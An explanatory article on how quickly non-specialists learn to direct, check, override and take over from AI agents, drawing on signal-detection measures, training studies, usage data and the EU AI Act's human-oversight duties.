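# How quickly non-specialists can learn to supervise unfamiliar AI systems

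## What supervising an automated system involves and how skill at it is measured

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it work and steps in when something goes wrong, instead of doing the task by hand. Pilots and nuclear plant operators have worked this way for decades, usually after long training. AI has brought supervisory control into ordinary offices. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human input between them. It can do work that its supervisor could not, but the supervisor still has to decide whether to accept the result. How fast people learn to supervise, and how good they eventually get, depends on the part of the job.

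A silent defect is an error in output that looks complete and passes the checks provided. For example, a clerk at a small charity might give an AI agent 300 travel claims and ask for a spreadsheet showing what the charity owes each volunteer. The agent returns a tidy workbook with a summary page and a note that every total reconciles. The clerk must approve the workbook before the payments go out. In eleven rows the agent has entered Swiss francs as euros, but the totals still reconcile because it added the wrong figures correctly.

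### Five abilities

The clerk starts by telling the tool which exchange rate applies, what to do about a missing receipt, and whether a hotel bill and a daily allowance can go on the same claim. Better instructions might have prevented the trouble with the francs. They also produce better-looking work, so people can easily mistake ease with a tool for supervisory competence, which is the measured ability to catch and correct a system's errors without rejecting its correct work. Even a year of excellent instructions would not show whether a clerk had that ability.

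A failure model is a supervisor's working idea of when and how a tool goes wrong. The clerk has it before opening the workbook, and a clerk with a decent one for this agent would check the foreign-currency rows first.

Noticing an error in a given output is separate from knowing where the agent tends to fail. The clerk may know that currencies are a weak spot and still miss the error in row 212 at the end of the day, while someone with no idea how the agent works may question a train fare of 1,900 euros. Checking every claim against its receipt would also catch the currency error, and people often do start redoing the task instead of overseeing it, but then the agent saves no time.

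A supervisor may need to override the agent when it recommends something. Suppose it marks one claim as a duplicate and proposes refusing it, but the clerk remembers that two volunteers shared a taxi and paid half each. To override the agent, the clerk has to trust that memory over a definite recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, lists what a person needs at this point: authority to intervene, relevant skill, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation. A person can see the error plainly and still lack any of these.

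Taking over means finishing the job without the agent, for example when it has stalled at claim 180 and the payments are due that night. The clerk has to be able to do the task and work out what state the agent left it in.

Gaube and colleagues divide effective oversight into three steps of increasing difficulty. The first is handover, where people take control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is error detection. The third is "synergy", where the person intervenes on bad outputs and trusts good ones well enough that the pair does better than either alone. That order suits a trained operator, but handover may be the hardest step for someone who could not have built the spreadsheet themselves.

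### Two kinds of novice

A novice, or non-specialist, can be new to the tool, new to the subject the tool works on, or new to both. An accountant with twenty years' experience who has never used an AI agent has domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the subject, but no failure model. A student who runs agents all day but has never processed an expense claim is in the opposite position. He expects the agent to have trouble with currencies, but he may not see anything wrong with paying a meal allowance on top of a hotel bill that already includes dinner.

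Organisations use both kinds of people. Gaube and colleagues write that overseers may be experts in the task or people trained specifically to monitor AI systems, and that oversight increasingly requires technical knowledge of how models behave and go wrong. It matters a great deal which kind of novice took part in a training study, because if a two-hour course turns accountants into good supervisors of an accounting agent, they may be relying mostly on what they learned in years of accounting work.

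### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. The clerk who approves the francs because the workbook shows no warnings makes an omission error. Refusing the taxi claim because the agent flagged it as a duplicate would be a commission error.

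Complacency is checking a system less than its real error rate warrants, so skipping checks is not complacent in itself. A clerk who spot-checks one claim in fifty may be acting sensibly if the agent gets one claim in a hundred thousand wrong, but this agent got eleven wrong in 300. Failures are rare in most working systems, so supervisors seldom learn the true error rate from experience.

The standard review of this research is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency when people had several things to do at once and their manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. Beginners and experts both showed it, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They also found that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

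If that holds for AI agents, it limits what any course can achieve. But a course that halved the number of commission errors would still be worth running, even though it would not "prevent" them. The review also covered decision aids from 2010 and earlier, and a supervisor of an AI agent faces a different mix of tasks and errors. The finding is a good reason to doubt that familiarity alone will make people careful, but it leaves open how much more a well-designed exercise can help.

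### Telling skill from suspicion

Both kinds of automation-bias error involve accepting bad work. A supervisor can also fail by rejecting good work, and a measure that ignores this will give the highest score to someone who rejects everything. The measure must also cover the results of supervision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

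Signal-detection theory, a branch of psychology, provides suitable measures of this skill. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used the theory. Participants confirmed or rejected information that an AI system had extracted, a task similar to the clerk's.

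The theory pictures a reviewer who looks at each output, comes away with some amount of evidence that it is faulty, and flags it if the evidence passes a threshold. Faulty outputs give off more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, so any threshold produces some mistakes. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. It captures how well the person tells faulty outputs from sound ones, whatever their general level of suspicion. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, and it captures how readily the person calls an output faulty. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same measures to language models that must decide when to act, gives the usual formulas. With F for the false-alarm rate, they are:

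d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and F is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags by mistake. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means the reviewer flags them readily. The formulas assume that the evidence has the same spread for faulty and sound outputs.

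Suppose a reviewer checks 200 spreadsheets, of which 20 are faulty, and flags 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Then z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53. The table compares these results with the same reviewer's results after a lecture on being sceptical of AI and after a course that taught them to spot errors. All the figures are invented for illustration.

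| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Faulty caught, of 20 | Sound sent back, of 180 | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 12 | 18 | 87% |
| After the lecture | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.08 | 15 | 36 | 79.5% |
| After the course | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 16 | 18 | 89% |

After the lecture, the reviewer catches 15 errors instead of 12, but d′ has hardly changed. The reviewer has become more suspicious of everything but no better at telling good work from bad, and sends back six more sound spreadsheets for each extra error caught. Counting only the errors caught therefore makes the lecture look more successful than it was. The extra rejections can still be worthwhile if a missed error is very expensive. The course increases the number of errors caught without increasing the number of sound spreadsheets wrongly rejected.

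Plain accuracy, shown in the last column, is nearly useless as a test of supervision when faults are uncommon. Someone who approved all 200 spreadsheets unread would make the correct decision 90% of the time, more often than any of the three.

Training can raise sensitivity. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), researchers taught intelligence analysts to tell AI-generated images from real ones. Because the training set contained 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, the analysts might simply have learned to answer "AI" more often. There is little sign of this in the signal-detection figures. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the criterion's shift of −0.12 toward answering "AI" was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.230). The researchers had also chosen real images with ordinary flaws, such as compression marks,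 so that analysts would not treat every flaw as proof that an image was AI-generated. The gain in sensitivity is modest. With this gain and c unchanged, the reviewer at the top of the table would catch about 13 faulty spreadsheets instead of 12 and send back about 13 sound ones instead of 18.

The appearance of the work can also shift the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study with language models as overseers, distinguishes two effects that a long, rigorous-looking record of an agent's steps might have. It might make the overseer less watchful, so that errors become harder to catch and d′ falls. Or each additional step might give the overseer another reason for doubt, so that c moves toward rejection and the overseer rejects more correct work, while d′ stays the same. The remedies would differ, since an overseer who doubts too much gains little from more practice at finding errors.

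These measures have to be adapted for overriding. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) considers only cases where the person's first answer disagreed with the AI's. A hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice, so a negative c means readiness to accept advice, whereas for a reviewer who flags faults it means readiness to flag. Some of the study's datasets did not record first answers, so the paper estimates acceptance in those by comparing a group that got advice with one that did not. Suppose 40% of people answer a question correctly unaided, and 70% do when the AI gives them the right answer. The advice could have raised the share of correct answers by 60 percentage points and raised it by 30, so the estimated acceptance rate is 0.5. Such an estimate describes the group and can't be used to identify which individuals can resist bad advice.

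All of this requires the tester to know which outputs are faulty, so testers often insert known errors on purpose. They need to insert enough of them, because with only ten faulty items, the gap between an H of 0.60 and one of 0.80 is two items. Small tests also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty items, and doing the same for false alarms and sound items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used this correction. When faults are scarce, however, the correction can produce a misleading d′. The person who approved all 200 spreadsheets unread would get a d′ of about 0.79, despite having shown no ability to detect faults. With equal numbers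 of faulty and sound items, the figure would be zero.

### Speed and ceiling

A test score from one afternoon describes where a person is on that afternoon. To describe learning, a simple curve will do:

P(t) = P∞ − (P∞ − P0)e^(−t/τ)

P(t) is performance after t hours of practice, measured, for instance, by d′. P0 is performance at the start, and P∞ is the plateau, where further practice of the same kind brings little more improvement. The constant τ (tau) sets the speed of learning. After τ hours the learner has closed about 63% of the gap between start and plateau, and after 3τ hours about 95%.

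Learning speed and ceiling can vary independently. Suppose novices who start at a d′ of 1.0 take one of two courses, the first with a τ of 2 hours and a plateau of 1.6, the second with a τ of 10 hours and a plateau of 2.6. After two hours the first group is at about 1.38 and the second at about 1.29, so someone who ran only a short study would choose the first course. The second group overtakes the first just before the fourth hour, and by ten hours it has reached about 2.01, while the first has levelled off at about 1.60.

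Most training studies test people once before training and once after, which gives two data points for a curve with three unknowns. The gain of 0.36 among the intelligence analysts, for example, could mean that they had reached their plateau or that they had barely begun to improve. Finding the plateau takes repeated tests over a longer period. Real learners also improve less smoothly than the curve suggests, because they forget things, have bad days and sometimes jump to a new level when they change their method. And there is no reason to expect τ to be the same for all five abilities. A person might learn to direct an agent in an afternoon but need months to learn to notice its errors reliably, or never learn to.

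### Trained overseers in EU law

These questions have begun to matter to employers because Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the main high-risk areas, including employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement and border control. Using an agent for the clerk's travel claims would probably not count as high-risk, but using one to rank job applicants for the same charity probably would.

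The duty does not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a July 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in those areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

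Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The clerk needed most of these abilities. The list does not include carrying on with the task by hand. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of that mention. Awareness is an awkward target because a warning about over-reliance could easily work like the lecture in the table, shifting the criterion without changing sensitivity.

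Neither article specifies an amount of training, a test or a pass mark. The July 2026 law left the wording of the training duty unchanged and added Article 26 to the list of provisions for which the Commission is to issue guidelines. But it stated that the broader duty to support AI literacy among staff, which covers AI systems generally, does not require employers to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

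Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a trade-off between two ways of checking compliance. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical tests take a lot of resources and have to cover very different workplaces. A checklist can confirm that the clerk attended a course. Measuring the clerk's H and F would require a set of workbooks, some with planted failures, and someone would still have to decide what scores are good enough for the job.

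## Learning to direct the tool

Directing a tool means setting it a task, giving it instructions and getting a usable result. Newcomers learn this faster than any other part of supervision, often within minutes and rarely in more than a couple of days, largely because designers build much of the skill the job used to require into the tool. For the same reason, a newcomer's good results are weak evidence that they could cope if the tool went wrong.

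### Drones and heart scans

In *Collaborative Micro Aerial Vehicle exploration of outdoor environments* (2010), Pitman gave fourteen people three minutes of training on an iPhone app for flying a small drone. They then used a real drone to search for targets in a simulated town, and thirteen succeeded without crashing. MIT News contrasted the three minutes with the thousands of hours that military pilots spend learning to fly drones.

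The app did most of the flying. A user could tap a series of points on a map for the drone to fly to on its own, or tilt the phone to nudge it in some direction. Software turned each tilt into a short hop to a nearby position, so a clumsy gesture did little harm. Cummings, Jackson and colleagues later took the app outdoors, again with users who had three minutes of training. But they flew the drone in an open field, on a tether and inside a software boundary.

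In *CODA*, Solovey, Ryan and Cummings (2020) analysed the flights of 35 people, recruited at a university, who steered a simulated drone through a building to find and read two signs. Each person watched a three-minute demonstration and practised for three minutes. They then made two flights of up to seven minutes each, one with the original controls and one with an added display that warned of nearby obstacles. Of the 35 people, 31 crashed at least once with the original controls, and 26 did with the warnings. Only two people completed both flights without crashing.

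They also did not improve between flights, averaging 2.63 crashes on the first and 2.89 on the second, a difference small enough to be chance. Lag in the simulated video explains some of the trouble, and two short flights are far too few to show where people's performance would level off. Still, three minutes had been enough to learn the app but not to learn to fly among obstacles, which the earlier users had never had to do.

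Operators normally need years of training to find the standard views of the heart on ultrasound, but AI software can now guide beginners. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Amyloidosis*, a review, describes a study published in 2021 in which Narang and colleagues gave eight nurses with no ultrasound experience a system that provided turn-by-turn instructions for moving the probe. The nurses' scans were good enough to judge the size of the right ventricle in 92.5% of cases.

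Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, tested a different system in France and the United States. Eight more nurses new to ultrasound had half a day of training, practised on up to nine patients and then scanned 30 patients each. Five cardiologists assessed the scans without knowing whether a nurse or an expert had made them. They found all 240 of the nurses' examinations good enough to answer the four main questions, including the size and function of the left ventricle. Quality was already high in each nurse's first ten examinations.

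This software monitors the image and records automatically once the view is good enough. It made about two-thirds of the nurses' recordings, and 99.7% of those were of diagnostic quality. The nurses chose when to record about one clip in nine, and 40.5% of those were of diagnostic quality. These were probably harder cases, since the nurses likely recorded by hand mainly when the software could not detect a good view. Even so, the software clearly did much of the quality control. The trial had no group of nurses working without guidance, and the software's maker funded the trial and employs four of the paper's authors.

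According to *Implementing focused echocardiography and AI-supported analysis in a population-based survey in Lesotho*, sixteen nurses and nurse-assistants learned in two days to record one view of the heart with a hand-held device. Cardiologists, not the nurses, interpreted the images. An AI system could evaluate 628 of the 754 files the nurses and nurse-assistants uploaded, and a cardiologist confirmed its results for 514 of those. A two-day course in taking the pictures would have done little to help a nurse pick out the other 114.

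### Practising with an agent

*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigated whether people can be trained efficiently in the teamwork skills needed to work with AI agents. Other experiments have compared specific training methods.

In *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024), volunteers ran two railway networks in a virtual-reality game, with help from an agent that carried out spoken requests. Four people practised at their own pace and could use the agent or ignore it. Another four had scaffolded practice, in which an experimenter told them what to ask the agent for and when. In a second practice session, this group had to make a move through the agent every 30 seconds.

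All four people with scaffolded practice used the agent in the test sessions, about once for every twelve actions of their own. Only one of the four self-paced players used it. Five more volunteers later had the scaffolded practice, and they all used the agent too. The scaffolded players delivered no more passengers than the self-paced ones, but with four people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

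A follow-up, *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that people with scaffolded practice did tend to score higher. The agent's help made the most difference in the most critical periods of the game, so knowing when to use it may matter more than using it often. Guided practice seems to be a quick way to get people to stop ignoring an agent. However, a player who uses the agent often or scores well might still not notice if it built the wrong line.

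*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) measures how long a head start from training lasts. Sixty university students and staff, nearly all of them experienced video-game players, flew one aircraft in a reconnaissance game while an AI agent flew another. Twenty read a six-page description of the agent, twenty had a practice round with it, and twenty learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes.

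The agent's aircraft could take more damage than the player's, so it made sense to send the agent to inspect enemy weapons. Both trained groups did this sooner than the untrained group. But the untrained players began to work it out, and by the last two rounds all three groups were playing in much the same way. The training gave people a head start of roughly eight minutes. Average scores were nearly identical, at 1,275 for the untrained group, 1,287 for those who had read the description and 1,295 for those who had practised.

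Many people who read the description left all the dangerous work to the agent and never tried anything else. This kept their scores steady but prevented many of them from reaching the highest scores. People who had practised with the agent were more willing to experiment.

Afterwards, everyone answered three questions about what the agent would do in a given situation. The trained groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the untrained group averaged 1.5, the score expected from guessing between two options. The difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.37). After sixteen minutes of play, people who had settled into a workable routine with the agent still could not reliably predict its behaviour.

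### Four hundred thousand coding sessions

People now direct most AI agents in ordinary language, so they have few controls to learn, but they still have to know what to ask for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

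A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Novices in this study are new to the subject of the task, whatever their experience with the tool. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and can spot the case it gets wrong.

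The study's strictest measure, verified success, requires the transcript to indicate that the user achieved their goal and to contain at least one solid piece of evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's own confirmation. Sessions rated as novice reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. On a looser measure that includes partial success, the rates were 77% and 91–92%. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject brought nearly as much benefit as mastery.

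The pattern was similar when something went visibly wrong, for example when a test failed or the user became frustrated. Of these sessions, 4% of those rated novice and 15% of those rated expert still ended in verified success. Another 19% of the novice sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. All these comparisons are between sessions of the same kind, subject and month and of similar estimated value, and they account for whether the user worked in software.

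Having a software job made little difference to success. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29% of the time. Counting partial successes, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software workers on verified success, though Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. Non-programmers, or at least those who choose to use a coding agent, can evidently get it to produce working code.

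The relationship between expertise and success is harder to interpret. The model rated users' expertise on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Asking for the right checks and correcting the agent are part of supervision, and doing both would have raised a user's rating. The higher success rate of "experts" may therefore be partly due to their checking and correcting. The study cannot show that people who direct an agent well also supervise it well, because its rating combines the two.

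The rating and the outcome also came from the same transcript. If Claude had to keep correcting the user and the session failed, the user would look like a novice for much the same reason that the session looked like a failure. Comparing similar tasks does not remove this problem. The comparison between occupations is less prone to it, because the model inferred occupation from evidence such as project files and vocabulary.

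A session can also count as a verified success when the work contains errors the user didn't notice. If the charity clerk's agent had reported that every total reconciled, and the clerk had thanked it and approved the workbook, the session could have counted as a verified success with eleven rows of francs still entered as euros. A session in which a novice noticed nothing wrong might not be counted among those that hit trouble either, because one of the signs of trouble was a complaint from the user. Anthropic could not observe what happened to the work after a session ended.

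### Long-standing users

The coding study did not follow anyone from novice to intermediate, so it does not show how long that takes. Anthropic (2026) came closer to measuring this in an analysis published in March. It took Claude conversations from one week in February and compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. As in the coding study, a Claude model judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

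The long-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They might have brought easier tasks, or tasks that suited Claude better, so the researchers also compared users within the same narrow type of task, such as valuing a company. That reduced the gap to about 3 points. With further controls for the model, the kind of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

Those controls for task and country do not show whether anyone had learned anything. The people who signed up early chose to do so, and many may have been good with this sort of tool from the start. A programmer who joined in the first months and a retired teacher who joined last week differ in background as well as sign-up date, even if they use the tool for the same task in the same country.

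Survivorship bias is a separate problem, because the data include only people who were still using Claude in February, and those who got poor results were probably more likely to have quit. This attrition alone can produce a gap between new and long-standing users. For example, half of a group of 100 new users might succeed in 50% of their conversations and the other half in 80%, for an average of 65%. If 25 of the weaker users and 5 of the stronger ones leave over six months, and the rest use Claude equally often, the average rises to about 69% although nobody has improved.

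Anthropic states both problems and describes learning by doing as one possible explanation. Even if the whole gap came from learning, it would be small for half a year or more of use. That would fit a skill that people mostly acquire early, but the evidence for an early plateau is weak, because the comparison group included people who had joined five months before and time since signing up is a poor measure of hours of practice. Following the same users from their first week and giving them comparable tasks every month would be a much better test.

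### The consultants and the prompting overview

Random assignment avoids self-selection and survivorship. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants knew their field well, but GPT-4, the AI model in the study, was only a few months old. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompt engineering, meaning how to word requests to an AI model. The overview used videos and documents to explain and illustrate effective ways of using the tool.

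About half of the consultants had to advise a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply gave it the instructions and the documents.

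The other consultants worked on a new shoe by completing 18 smaller tasks that GPT-4 handled well, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. Their results are in the last row of the table.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time on the brand task | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence of the brand advice, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
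| Quality of the shoe work, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

GPT-4 clearly made the consultants less accurate on the brand task. The overview appears to have lowered their accuracy by about another 10 points, but this is less certain, because the p-values for the difference between the two GPT-4 groups are 0.08 to 0.10, depending on the controls, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence that the overview made people faster on this task is stronger (p = 0.02 or below).

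On the shoe tasks, the same overview slightly improved the quality of the work (p = 0.01). Together, the results are what one would expect if the overview led people to rely more on GPT-4 without making them better at judging when to rely on it. In signal-detection terms, that would be a change in criterion with no gain in sensitivity. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because different consultants did the two kinds of work and each person on the brand task gave only one answer. Showing that prompting lessons generally make people worse at tasks the AI gets wrong would also require testing more than one such task.

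GPT-4 as it was in 2023 is long out of date, and a current model might well choose the right brand, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often consultants would go wrong today. But a manager reviewing the advice would face the same difficulty with any model that got a case like this wrong. The graders, who did not know the right answer, gave higher marks for coherence to the consultants who had used GPT-4. Those consultants also scored higher when the researchers later analysed the recommendations for the wrong brand separately. Anyone who judged the overview by how well the work read would have thought it a success on both kinds of task.

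## Learning where the tool fails

The consultants who chose the wrong brand lacked a failure model. They had no particular reason to distrust GPT-4 when the deciding detail was in the interviews rather than the spreadsheet. People can build a failure model by using a tool and noticing its mistakes, but this takes a very long time if the tool seldom fails. Researchers have tried several shortcuts, with mixed results.

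### The wait for a failure

Suppose the charity from the earlier example buys a better agent, which gets one travel claim in 200 wrong, with errors falling at random. The chance that 50 claims in a row are right is 0.995^50, or about 78%, so most new clerks would finish their first 50 claims without seeing an error. They would have learned little about the agent, because one that got a claim in 20 wrong would still produce 50 correct claims in a row about 8% of the time.

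If the tool gets 0.5% of claims wrong, a clerk must process about 598 claims to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error (0.995^598 ≈ 0.05). Encountering ten errors takes 2,000 claims on average.

These figures assume that the clerk notices every error. If the clerk notices only 28% of them, the rate of noticed errors falls to 0.005 × 0.28 = 0.0014, and the clerk notices the first one after about 714 claims on average.

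| Claims needed | Clerk notices every error | Clerk notices 28% |
|---|---|---|
| First noticed error, on average | 200 | 714 |
| 95% chance of noticing at least one | 598 | 2,139 |
| Ten noticed errors, on average | 2,000 | 7,143 |

At 40 claims a day, 714 claims take about 18 working days and 7,143 take most of a working year.

A clerk needs to see several errors to build a failure model, or a picture of where the tool goes wrong, because a single error has too many possible explanations. If 200 of the 2,000 claims are in a foreign currency and seven of the ten errors are among them, the agent gets 3.5% of the foreign-currency claims wrong and 0.17% of the others, which is a pattern worth acting on. A clerk who had noticed only one of the ten errors could blame the currency, the volunteer's handwriting or bad luck.

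The errors a clerk notices are also a biased sample. They will mostly be obvious ones, such as a train fare of 1,900 euros, so the clerk may come to believe that the agent's mistakes are easy to see. The clerk won't learn about the less visible errors unless someone else finds them and points them out. Errors often cluster, too. If the agent enters eleven rows of francs as euros, the clerk learns about only one kind of mistake, and a long stretch without errors may only mean that no recent expenses were in francs.

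### Learning from visible errors

People can learn a tool's weaknesses quickly when it fails often and they find out each time. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a game in which online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so nobody could learn to do the task itself, but Marvin's mistakes followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square.

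Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. A worker could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average. Someone who had learned the rule could accept its advice on everything except the blue squares and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

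The workers' scores rose and then levelled off within the first 75 objects, which would have included about 15 of Marvin's errors. If a tool failed only once in 200 cases, a person would have to review about 3,000 cases to see 15 errors.

Some errors are easier to learn than others. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by the same team (not the 2026 study with the same short title), tested this in the game. Workers formed a better idea of when the AI would fail if a few features described its errors and it failed every time those features appeared. An agent's errors would be much harder to learn if it misread francs in some workbooks but not in others.

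People also give some results more weight than others. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted a learning model to the choices of people who saw an AI's answers and its confidence in them. When the AI was overconfident, its mistakes changed people's general trust more than its successes did (learning rates of 0.46 for mistakes and 0.29 for successes). When it was underconfident, successes counted for more (0.51, against 0.14 for mistakes). This is sensible, since a confident mistake is informative. But because general trust covers the whole tool, someone who becomes warier after one bad answer still doesn't know where to expect the next one.

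### Drilling people on learned rules

Instead of waiting for failures, an organisation can look for them in past cases and teach people what it finds. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated both steps. In the researchers' earlier work, people had studied examples and written their own descriptions of where an AI was strong or weak. Only half of them got the descriptions right, and those who did made significantly better decisions afterwards. The newer method writes the descriptions for them:

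1. Some people do the task alone and others do it with the AI, while the system records when they use its answer. Comparing the human and AI answers with the truth shows whether using or ignoring the AI would have been better in each case.
2. An existing model turns each case into a point in a mathematical space in which similar cases lie close together.
3. A search looks for a region of that space where one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most errors. A region can't be too small or too large, most of its cases must agree on the rule, and the rule must bring some minimum gain. The search then repeats to find further regions, counting only what each adds to the rules already found.
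4. A language model describes the region in words, after seeing 15 cases from inside it and 5 from outside. The system then finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model rewrites the description to deal with both. In one example, "the highway during the night" became a clear and uncongested highway at night, because the first version had also let in busy streets.
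5. The trainee gets one lesson per region. They answer a sample case with the AI's output in view and learn whether they and the AI were right. Then they see the rule, the human and AI accuracy in that region and more examples. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The gain in the third step depends on what people already do. For a region N, it is

G(N) = Σ [loss under people's present habits − loss under the rule],

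summed over the cases in N. If everyone already ignores the AI on foggy roads, a rule telling them to do so has no gain, however bad the AI is in fog. The method can also find places where people should use the AI more. It is therefore looking for errors in the human's failure model, which are not always the same as errors by the AI.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on people recruited online, who were familiar with traffic lights but new to the AI. In one task, participants judged whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. Each group of about 50 people saw a card describing the AI and its accuracy on broad types of image, and each person then judged 20 images per test condition. In the other task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model that also gave a one-sentence explanation.

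| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After the lessons, with rules also on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Rules on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People also took about two seconds less per image. The lessons made no difference on the questions, perhaps because GPT-3.5's explanations often contained statements of uncertainty.

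MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that advising people when to trust the AI, without training them, made them perform worse. This happened only on the question-answering task, where accuracy fell by about 5 points and people took six seconds longer per question, and the evidence for it is weak (corrected p = 0.10). On the traffic-light task, people who got the advice without training scored higher than those who got neither, although that difference could also be due to chance.

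It is less clear whether the learned rules helped. Another group practised with feedback on cases from a different region-finding method, without the written rules, and reached 80.4%. The full method's 2.2-point lead over that group could easily be due to chance, so ordinary practice with feedback may account for much of the gain. Nobody retested the participants a week later.

The method also needs many cases with known answers, including many failures. The traffic-light AI was wrong about one time in five, but a file of 10,000 past claims handled by the charity's new agent would contain only about 50 errors, and someone would have to find them first.

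### Practice at disagreeing

In much real work, nobody can tell afterwards which decision was right. Since 2016, staff who answer child-maltreatment hotlines in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a screening tool that helps them prioritise reports. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports, based on interviews at the agency, that staff had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it.

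*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised online experiment on this kind of screening. Novices practised making decisions with an AI's predictions, at a faster pace than real screening and with nothing at stake. Their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. The novices explained their decisions using the written account of each case, which the AI had not seen.

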